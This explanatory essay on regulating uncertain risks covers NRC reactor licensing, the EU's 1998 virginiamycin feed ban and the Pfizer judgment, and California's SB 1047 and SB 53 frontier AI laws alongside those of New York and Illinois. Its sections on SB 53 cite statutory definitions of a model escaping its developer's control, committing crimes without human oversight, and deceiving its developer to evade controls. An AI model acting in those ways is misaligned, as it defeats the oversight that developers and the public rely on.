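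In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, a voluntary set of rules for new reactors that Congress had called for in 2019. Risk assessment mostly supplements the prescribed engineering under the older rules, but Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, reports that Part 53 makes it central to deciding which equipment matters most for safety and how to plan for emergencies, and has applicants propose their own risk measures and targets. The final text dropped ALARA, the principle that radiation doses should be kept as low as reasonably achievable. A separate proposal of July 2026 would rewrite much of the older licensing framework. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One* reports that the commissioners expected to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

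By November the NRC had also finished rules that let applicants reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors and that speed up licensing hearings. On 17 November it published another rule, which would narrow the work of its independent committee of safety advisers and was due to take effect in February 2027 unless it drew significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

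If an applicant chooses its own measure of risk, the regulator must be able to tell when the applicant has wrongly treated pump failures as independent. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House budget for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more jobs.

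## The EU ban on antibiotics in animal feed, precaution and proportionality

For thirty years European farmers mixed small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin into the feed of pigs, poultry and calves to make them grow faster on less food. In December 1998 the national ministers in the Council of the European Union banned the practice. They feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. Nobody had shown that this had happened, and the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate danger. Unlike reactor engineers, who could at least count pump failures, scientists could not observe the transfer of resistance outside a laboratory.

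### Resistance in turkeys, rats and a farmer

Virginiamycin belongs to a family of antibiotics called streptogramins. French doctors had long prescribed another streptogramin, and doctors hoped that a new one, Synercid, would cure hospital patients infected with *Enterococcus faecium* or *Staphylococcus aureus* when the standard drug, vancomycin, no longer worked. But bacteria that resist one streptogramin may also resist the others. The harm was therefore easy to name: patients might die of infections that Synercid would otherwise have cured. A suitable measure would have been the yearly number of these deaths caused by bacteria that had acquired their resistance on farms, but nobody could estimate that number.

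Sweden banned all growth-promoting antibiotics in 1986. When it joined the EU in 1995, it could keep its ban only until the end of 1998, and the EU had to respond by then to its request to change the common rules. In January 1998, Denmark forced the EU to address the question by banning virginiamycin, one of ten antibiotics the EU then allowed in feed, according to Irish parliamentary records (Oireachtas, 1998). A safeguard clause let member states impose temporary bans if new information showed a danger.

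The EU's Court of First Instance later reviewed the evidence in *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002). Danish researchers had found resistant *E. faecium* in 22% of pork products and 54% of poultry products on sale. A Dutch farmer and one of his turkeys carried resistant strains with the same genetic fingerprint. One strain of *E. faecium* passed a resistance gene to another in a test tube, and then in the guts of laboratory rats. Some bacteria from people also carried resistance genes.

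Each finding had a weakness. The farmer might have infected the turkey, or both might have picked up the bacteria elsewhere. The laboratory work used nearly identical strains, which exchange genes more readily, and the rats lacked normal gut bacteria. The scientific committee concluded in July 1998 that a full assessment needed figures on how much resistance passes from livestock to people, and how this compares with the effect of doctors' prescriptions. It was confident that no harm would occur while these figures were gathered. Danish monitoring had found no cases of vancomycin-resistant *E. faecium*, so Danish hospitals did not yet need Synercid. The committee gave its opinion before it could consider the rat experiment.

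The European Commission nevertheless proposed banning virginiamycin and three other growth promoters. Farmers Weekly's *Four antibiotics seem set to be banned soon* (1998) put their share of the market at about 80%. In a committee of national officials, ten countries voted in favour, Spain, Portugal and Belgium voted against, and France and Italy abstained. There were too few votes in favour, so the proposal went to the ministers, who adopted it on 17 December. The ban took effect on 1 July 1999. Four other growth promoters stayed on the market. A British minister told Parliament that these were unrelated to any antibiotic used to treat people or animals (Hansard, *HC Deb 20 May 1999 vol 331 c450W*, 1999).

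### More than a hypothesis, less than proof

Pfizer, the world's only maker of virginiamycin, asked the court to annul the ban and to suspend it while the case went on. The court's president refused the suspension in June 1999, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the protection of public health, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999).

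Pfizer's lawyers accepted at the hearing that resistant bacteria could pass from animals to people, but argued that the ministers should have waited for proof that resistance to streptogramins had passed this way. When the judges asked what would count as proof, Pfizer named the first human infection, the first colonisation of a human gut, or the first transfer of resistance to a person. Scientists on both sides agreed that such proof would be extremely hard to get. *E. faecium* lives almost everywhere, including on vegetables and fish, so it is practically impossible to trace a resistant bacterium to a particular farm.

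The judges upheld the ban under the precautionary principle, which allows protective action despite scientific uncertainty about a serious risk. They ruled that the EU need not wait until it is fully apparent how real and serious a risk is, because the proof would come from the harm that the principle is meant to prevent. But *Precautionary Principle*, a law journal note on the case, quotes the judgment as ruling out a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk". The judges also ruled that a government may not aim for zero risk, because nobody can prove that an additive will never cause harm.

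Between these limits, the authority must obtain a scientific risk assessment that is as thorough as the circumstances and the urgency allow, and must decide what level of risk society should not accept. That decision is political, and may depend on how severe the harm would be and whether it would be reversible. If the authority rejects its scientific committee's opinion, it needs evidence of comparable quality. Here the Council could point to the rat experiment and to reports from the World Health Organization (WHO), the Dutch Health Council and a British House of Lords committee that all favoured restricting such drugs in feed.

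The Council thus needed less evidence than OSHA, which had to show that a significant risk from benzene was more likely than not. The Council never said how many failed treatments would be too many, and the judges did not require it to. Without such a number, it is hard to tell whether a given piece of evidence should change the decision.

In a companion judgment, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld a ban on bacitracin zinc even though the Council had not consulted the scientific committee about it. The judges accepted evidence about other antibiotics of the same class, according to the court's press release, published in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). A US court had struck down OSHA's rule on 428 chemicals partly because OSHA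 lacked separate evidence for each. The European approach is much quicker, but it may ban a harmless substance along with the dangerous ones in its class.

Later in 2002 the same court rejected a precautionary measure, annulling Commission decisions that had withdrawn several appetite suppressants from sale. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00*, the Commission had acted on exactly the same data it had considered four years earlier, and its view of the acceptable risk had not changed. Courts can also apply the precautionary principle against a lenient regulator. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, treats the principle as a limit on the EU's discretion and examines challenges to decisions that may protect people too little. In one, Sweden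 persuaded the court in 2007 to annul the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat.

### Suitable, necessary and not excessive

Evidence of a risk was not enough to justify the ban, which also had to be proportionate, as all EU measures must be, including the AI Act. A measure must be suitable for its aim and necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would also work, and its disadvantages must not be excessive compared with its aim. In agricultural policy, the judges would annul a measure only if it was manifestly inappropriate, which gave the Council wide discretion.

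Pfizer and its allies gave three reasons why the ban was unsuitable. The first was that resistance in people comes mainly from doctors overprescribing antibiotics. The judges replied that overprescribing called for further measures but did not make the ban useless.

The second was that the ban might be counterproductive, because without growth promoters more animals would fall ill and farmers would treat them with larger doses of antibiotics. The best evidence came from Sweden, where farms had serious animal health problems for about three years after 1986 but then overcame them by improving hygiene. Total antibiotic use fell, and productivity recovered except in pig farming, where it stayed 2% lower. Pig farmers lost a total of 74 million kronor and poultry farmers 12 million. But Sweden produced at most 1.5% of the EU's livestock output and kept its animals less crowded than Denmark or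 the Netherlands, so other countries could expect more problems. The judges also cited a view in the WHO report that small doses over a long period may encourage resistance more than large doses over a short one.

The third objection to the ban was that Europeans would still eat imported meat from animals that had received virginiamycin. Poultry imports amounted to about 2% of the EU's own production. The Council said 28% of these imports came from countries that allowed the drug in poultry feed, while Pfizer said 53%. Either figure amounted to about 1% of European production or less. The judges thought the EU could reasonably deal with its own farms first.

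Pfizer then argued that the EU had several less burdensome alternatives. It could have waited for research already under way, as the United States and Australia did. It could also have had vets control how much virginiamycin each animal ate, lowered the age at which farmers had to stop using the drug, or phased it out. The judges rejected all of these for much the same reason. Scientists regarded resistance as practically irreversible, so it would keep building up during any delay or partial restriction and might remain long after the drug was gone. Pfizer had not shown that its alternatives would protect people as well as a ban.

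Under that reasoning, the Council did not have to prove that virginiamycin was harming anyone, but Pfizer had to show that a milder rule would work, even though scientists knew too little to estimate how much any rule would reduce the harm. This makes a ban hard to defeat at the second step of the test. Pfizer's best proposal was perhaps a phase-out, since the scientific committee expected no harm for several years, but the Council had already allowed a six-month transition.

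The final step was to weigh the disadvantages of the ban against its aim. Pfizer stood to lose its sales, investment and many jobs, and it estimated that about half of the EU's farmers used the drug. Spanish pig and cattle producers expected to lose about €30 million. The judges held that public health could justify heavy losses. Farmers did not need growth promoters to produce meat, the EU still allowed substitutes for almost every kind of animal, and the ban was formally provisional. The judges treated cost-benefit analysis as part of this step, but they accepted national reports on the likely economic effects as sufficient, although nobody had put a value on the infections the ban would prevent.

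### World trade rules and the duty to review

Eleven months before the ministers banned virginiamycin, the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled on an older European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada had complained that the ban blocked their exports without good scientific reason. WTO rules let a country choose its own level of health protection but require it to base its measures on a risk assessment.

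The Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, held that the risk assessment need not quantify the risk or show that it exceeds a minimum size. The measure must be rationally related to the assessment, and a government may rely on a minority opinion from respected scientists. But a measure cannot rest only on the uncertainty that always remains because science can never prove a substance absolutely safe. The EU's court adopted nearly the same standard four years later.

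The EU lost the hormones case. Its studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but they did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert had estimated that such meat might give one woman in a million breast cancer. The Appellate Body gave this estimate little weight because he had not based it on research into those residues. The evidence on virginiamycin was more specific. It concerned the drug itself, resistant bacteria in meat on sale, and a plausible route to patients, although nobody had measured how often bacteria reached patients that way.

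WTO rules also allow provisional measures when there is too little evidence for a proper assessment. A government that uses this exception must seek the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The EU had not relied on the exception in 1998. Just Food's *EU agrees ban on certain hormones in livestock production* reports that the EU later approved a new law banning oestradiol, which its scientists had been warning about since 1999, and five other hormones, despite opposition from Spain and Portugal. This time the EU classified the bans on the other five as provisional.

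The European Commission included a similar duty in its February 2000 communication on the precautionary principle. It said precautionary measures should be proportionate, treat similar cases alike, and follow an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. Authorities should review the measures as new data arrive, and may decide who must produce those data. A measure may stay in force while the science is inconclusive and the risk still seems too high to accept.

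The Commission had to re-examine the virginiamycin ban by the end of 2000. Pfizer complained that the ban would spoil the field research, because nobody can study the effects of a drug on farms that no longer use it. The judges answered that several studies had continued, and that the Council could put health before research anyway. Still, a company that can no longer sell a product in Europe has less reason to pay for studies of it, so the evidence needed to lift a provisional ban may never be produced. None of the four antibiotics returned to European feed, and the EU banned the remaining four as growth promoters from January 2006.

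### Danish farms after the ban

Denmark had been monitoring resistance in farm animals since 1995, so its scientists could compare the years before and after its own ban. Sales of virginiamycin for feed rose from 2.6 tonnes in 1995 to 10.6 tonnes in 1997, then fell to 0.8 tonnes in the first half of 1998, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Assessment of Veterinary Medicinal Products in Denmark*. The share of *E. faecium* bacteria from chickens that were resistant to virginiamycin rose from 27% in 1995 to 66% in 1997, then fell to 34% by 2000.

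This is good evidence that the drug caused much of the resistance in chickens. It also suggests that "practically irreversible" was too strong, although a third of the bacteria were still resistant two years after the ban. Denmark had banned avoparcin, a growth promoter related to vancomycin, in 1995. Resistance to vancomycin in *E. faecium* from chickens fell from 73% to 6% in five years. In pigs, however, it stayed at about 20% until farmers also cut their use of another antibiotic, tylosin, because the genes for resistance to both drugs were linked.

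There is much less evidence about people. In one part of Germany, the share of healthy people who carried vancomycin-resistant enterococci fell from 12% in 1994 to 3% in 1997, after Germany banned avoparcin. That is consistent with animals having been a source, but there is no comparable record for streptogramins. In the 2010s, long after farmers had stopped using growth promoters, vancomycin-resistant enterococci spread through Danish hospitals, mainly in strains adapted to hospitals. Synercid never became the main antibiotic of last resort. Linezolid, from an unrelated family of antibiotics, arrived soon after it and took over much of that role.

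Danish farmers stopped using all growth promoters by the beginning of 2000. Total antibiotic use in Danish livestock fell by 54% between 1994 and 2001, from about 206 tonnes to 94, though 1994 was a peak year. Treatment of sick animals accounted for about 48 tonnes in 1996 and had roughly doubled by 2001, mostly because newly weaned piglets had more diarrhoea. The industry had predicted that extra treatment would cancel the reduction, but in Denmark it offset only part of it. The prediction was closer to the truth in the Netherlands, where vets prescribed more as growth promoters disappeared, and total use fell sharply only after the government set reduction targets around 2010.

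An expert panel convened by the WHO estimated that ending the use of antibiotic growth promoters in Denmark cost about €1 per pig, or 1% of the cost of production, and found no net cost for poultry. For about 23 million pigs a year, the total is €23 million. If we assume that a life saved is worth €2 million, the change would have to prevent about a dozen deaths a year in Denmark to justify its cost. Nobody has shown that it prevented close to that many. The risk analysts Louis Anthony Cox and Douglas Popken estimated in 2004 that an American ban on virginiamycin in chickens would prevent about two treatment failures and less than one death in five years.

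These figures, which make the ban on virginiamycin look hardly worthwhile, leave out some of what it was meant to protect. Cox and Popken counted failures of one drug over a short period and did not value the chance that resistance genes on farms would later stop a drug that hospitals needed more than Synercid from working. That risk may matter far more than two treatments, but nobody knows how to measure it.

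### The risks of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the precautionary principle, if taken literally, gives no guidance. In its strongest form it tells governments to act against any possible danger, even if the evidence is speculative. But action can create dangers too. A ban on virginiamycin might make piglets sick and increase the use of other antibiotics, so the principle would forbid both the drug and the ban. In practice, Sunstein says, people avoid the contradiction by noticing some risks and overlooking others. They tend to fear vivid or new dangers, and to mind losses more than missed gains.

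Defenders reply that few governments apply the strong form. The European version requires scientific evidence, and the judges considered whether the ban might backfire. This answers the charge of contradiction, but it makes precaution look more like ordinary cost-benefit analysis with rough numbers. Precaution still differs in how it treats mistakes. Wrongly banning virginiamycin would make meat slightly more expensive until the EU lifted the ban, whereas if the EU wrongly allowed the drug, hospitals might permanently lose a treatment. Sunstein himself accepts some extra precaution against irreversible or catastrophic harm.

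Resistance partly receded in Denmark while the ban stayed in place, which makes the comparison less one-sided. But the ministers gave up very little by banning virginiamycin, because it helped healthy animals gain weight and farmers had other ways to achieve that. If it had been the only treatment for a deadly pig disease, the same evidence from meat samples, rats and the Dutch farmer would have made a much weaker case for a ban.

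## California's frontier AI laws and the dispute over evidence

The ministers who banned virginiamycin had to defend their evidence in court. An American state legislature rarely has to, because it can impose a duty on companies without first making a finding about risk. California's legislators still had to persuade Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a frontier AI bill in September 2024, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. A year later he signed another bill with the same compute threshold but much lighter duties.

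### SB 1047 and reasonable care

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the vetoed bill, SB 1047. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

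The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The same thresholds applied when a model, acting with limited human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The bill did not say how many casualties counted as "mass". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

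The bill would have required developers to protect a covered model against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure before training it. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

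SB 1047's requirements rested on a duty to take reasonable care, the standard that American courts apply to drivers and doctors. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed this standard as a formula in which a person is negligent for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. As in break-even analysis, a court using this formula has to estimate, at least roughly, how likely the accident was, and SB 1047 provided no estimate.

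Instead it listed four things for a court to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of rivals with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk. The comparison with rivals is a little like the EPA's limits based on the best plants and has the same weakness. If every developer is careless, a careless protocol will look normal. But none of the four was conclusive.

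SB 1047 named the harm, partly specified its size and left the acceptable level of risk to judges. A developer could reasonably complain that, in a field where no such accident had happened, it could not know in advance what level of risk a judge would call unreasonable. The penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model just above the cost threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million.

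### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the public might feel safer than it was. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

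Newsom objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He contrasted it with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI that he had signed in the previous 30 days. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, and thought the state might well have to act alone.

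These reasons don't fit together very well. If evidence of catastrophic danger from the largest models was too weak, it was weaker still for the small ones Newsom thought the bill had missed. Rules that depend on use suit a program that screens job applicants, because a regulator can see its purpose, but they help much less when someone asks a general chatbot how to grow a pathogen without saying why. The complaint about evidence was the best of the three, since the bill could have blocked a model's release. But in his message, Newsom did not say what finding would have been enough, or how an analysis of growing capabilities would show how likely a harm was.

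Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI researchers had helped to write the bill, and he rejected any suggestion that it had no basis in evidence. He also said that companies' voluntary commitments are unenforceable. Newsom announced that he would work with experts including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that their task was to produce the "science-based trajectory analysis" that he had found missing.

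### How much evidence, and for which rules

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Li and colleagues argued that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks they address. Researchers disagreed widely about which dangers were serious, and a strict rule aimed at the wrong one would waste effort and might do harm.

Bommasani and colleagues wanted the evidence to concern marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If 20 out of 1,000 would-be poisoners could succeed with a search engine and 21 with a chatbot, the chatbot adds one successful poisoner. SB 1047 had used a rough version of this idea by excluding harm from information available elsewhere. They also asked for more research on risks, more openness from companies, monitoring of harms after release and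 better defences. They suggested that policymakers decide in advance how they would respond to particular findings, so that evidence would lead to action.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied that evidence is indispensable, but that the available evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. AI companies know most about their own models and choose what to publish. Researchers also find diffuse or new harms harder to study than harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. They argue that a high evidentiary bar will therefore lead governments to neglect certain risks systematically, even if everyone involved is honest.

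Casper and colleagues use history to argue that companies may not be honest. By 1950, studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies responded in 1954 with newspaper advertisements that questioned the findings and promised more research. The first federal warning labels appeared on cigarette packets in 1966. Oil companies similarly stressed the uncertainty of climate science in public after some of their own scientists had predicted global warming quite accurately.

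Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to help people find, study and discuss the risks. They list 15 regulatory goals that would serve this aim, including a register of models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A government can pursue most of them without knowing how dangerous any model is.

The historical argument is stronger for some rules than for others. Tobacco and oil companies disputed or concealed evidence that already existed, so a duty to disclose would have helped a great deal. The implications are less clear for a catastrophe that nobody, inside or outside a company, knows how to estimate. Casper and colleagues also chose two dangers that turned out to be real. A critic could instead cite the sweetener saccharin. Congress required a cancer warning on it in 1977 because it had caused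 tumours in rats, then dropped the warning in 2000 after scientists concluded that the mechanism did not apply to people. But that mistake imposed only a small burden, because Congress had required a label rather than a ban, and Casper and colleagues mostly propose rules that would also impose small burdens.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues demand strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and both sides want more disclosure and monitoring. But "highly committal" is undefined, and the sides disagree about policies that fall between the extremes. SB 1047 contained a duty to publish a safety protocol, which is plainly less committal than its ban on releasing a model that cost $100 million to train. Its duty to protect a model against theft is harder to classify, because it produces no evidence and may be expensive, but it doesn't stop anyone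 from selling anything.

In July 2025 Bommasani, Li and many of the same colleagues published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science*. They argued that policy should draw on scientific understanding and that one of its purposes should be to speed up the search for evidence. They recommended incentives for testing before release, more disclosure of safety practices, monitoring after release and legal protection for independent researchers who probe models for faults. Casper and colleagues had already made much the same recommendations.

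### The working group's report

The experts Newsom had recruited finished their work in June 2025. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepted as evidence modelling, simulations, comparisons with other industries and tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, as well as harms that have already occurred. A legislature that had to wait for observed harms could never act before the first catastrophe, so accepting other kinds of evidence was a significant concession to the supporters of SB 1047.

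The group also used tobacco and fossil fuels as examples to argue that governments should not rely on what companies choose to reveal. It recommended greater transparency, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and an incident reporting system so that the government could learn more about the risks. It took no position on any particular bill, and it gave Newsom no estimate of the probability of a catastrophe to help him decide how strict to be.

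### More than 50 people or more than $1 billion

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Its findings cite the working group's report and repeat several of its principles almost word for word. In the report, one of those principles names third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and public information as key instruments of transparency, but the legislature's version leaves out third-party evaluations.

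The statute, which ETO AGORA reproduces, replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
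- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Foundation models are the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models.

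The casualty figure is more precise than SB 1047's "mass casualties", and the dollar figure is twice as high. The statute gives no reason for choosing 50 people, and no calculation could justify that number. Because the figures apply to a single incident, ten attacks with 40 casualties each would fall outside the definition despite causing 400 in total. The definition also treats all incidents above the casualty threshold alike, whether they kill 51 people or a million.

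Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties. Each must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its models against theft, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Smaller frontier developers must publish a simpler report on each model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, and none may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

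Newsom's objections to compute thresholds had little effect on SB 53. The law still applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of whether they answer homework questions or run a power station. Its revenue test concentrates the duties on the biggest companies even more than SB 1047 did. SB 53 omits SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, along with the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory shutdown capability and the annual audit.

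### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

SB 53 specifies how big a harm must be but not how likely. "Foreseeable" and "material" presumably exclude far-fetched dangers, but the statute quantifies neither word and doesn't specify how much risk may remain after a developer has taken precautions. It requires each large developer to describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so the developer chooses both the measure and the point at which it will act.

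Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and tests show that both models would help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus but would not help a beginner. The first developer adds strict safeguards because its framework requires them once a model can help a trained biologist. The second releases its model without them because its framework requires them only once a model can help a beginner. If the yearly probability of an attack that kills more than 50 people is one in 10,000 with the safeguards and one in 100 without, the second developer has left a risk 100 times as large. Both have followed their frameworks, and SB 53 does not require either to calculate those probabilities or keep them below a given level.

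One defense of this arrangement is that a legislature that puts a bad number into a statute may be stuck with it for years, and it is doubtful that anyone can yet estimate such probabilities. Another is that published thresholds let journalists, rivals and legislators see when one company is laxer than another. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so companies may converge if standards bodies ever agree on a threshold.

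Still, somebody has to decide how much danger the public should bear, and California has left that decision to companies that profit from releasing the models. Justice Rehnquist complained in the benzene case that Congress had passed a hard choice about workers' lives to an agency. But an agency has to explain its decisions in court, while a developer that wants to relax its framework need only publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

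Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, hides an incident or publishes nothing, for at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and most frontier developers earn far more. Coglianese and Lazer warned that firms will plan carelessly if the regulator punishes them only for failing to carry out their plans. A related problem under SB 53 is that a company can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less in its framework.

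### Reports of accidents and near misses

SB 53 is a weaker source of evidence than it first appears. Theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters) or a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. An incident without injuries must be reported only if it caused more than $1 billion of damage or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls. Such deception counts only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

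SB 1047's reporting requirement was broader, covering any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of model weights, a serious failure of controls or a model acting on its own without a user's request. A developer that discovered its model weights had been stolen would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General, whereas under SB 53 it need not report the theft as an incident if nobody has been hurt. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators deliberately narrowed some categories of incident in September 2025 to those that cause harm.

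The change makes reporting less burdensome, but it excludes the most informative reports. Reactor engineers could estimate the chance of a meltdown because they counted stuck valves and failed pumps, most of which hurt nobody. If California records mainly injuries, it may have nothing to count until a serious accident happens. In this respect, the bill that Newsom rejected for lack of evidence would have produced more evidence than the law he signed.

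Other parts of SB 53 do help. Employees who assess critical safety risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, and the law forbids retaliation against them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming the companies, and the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions. The department must review which models and developers the law should apply to, but it does not have to reconsider the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, or the lack of a stated probability.

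### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version defined the harm as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to change it. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with one that repeats California's statement that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

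New York also adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law requires no third-party audits and sets lower fines than the original proposal, but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. California normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

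Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. In an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the definition of catastrophic risk begins with the same wording as California's, including the threshold of "more than 50" people. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the enacted law closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds but adds a mandatory independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audits start in 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

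| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | "Mass casualties" or, for some harms, $500 million | More than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion | As in California | As in California |
| Acceptable level of risk | No "unreasonable risk", for courts to judge | No level set | No level set | No level set |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
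| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Because the three states' laws agree, developers can write one framework for all of them. But New York and Illinois copied California's figures, so the agreement is not independent support for those figures. New York moved from 100 casualties to 50 to match California, and bills in Congress have since borrowed the same 50 casualties and $1 billion.

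### What California asks auditors to verify

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, both about the people who check AI developers. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to be registered with the state. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

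The auditor must tell the company whether it has adopted and followed its own safety standards and protocols, so far as the audit covers them. The report must describe any deficiencies, suggest remedies where appropriate, and disclose what the auditor could not examine. Auditors should follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". They may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. These rules help guard against the lenient auditors that firms might otherwise choose. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require the auditor to publish it or send it to the state.

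Such an audit would find nothing wrong with either of the two virus-testing companies if each had followed its framework. It would confirm that the second company waited for a model that could help a beginner, but it would not have to establish whether waiting was safe.

SB 813 comes closer to supplying the missing measure. It creates a category of "independent verification organisations", which the state will designate for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The Government Operations Agency must decide by January 2028 what qualifies an organisation, after consulting working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each designated organisation must report its standards and methods to the agency and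 the legislature every year.

Earlier versions would have gone further. The bill at first let private bodies certify models if they had a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In injury lawsuits, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A later draft, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, directed a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, with a legal minimum and a more demanding level for safety. The enacted law contains neither scheme. It calls for the organisations to propose a measure but doesn't specify what level of risk to accept.

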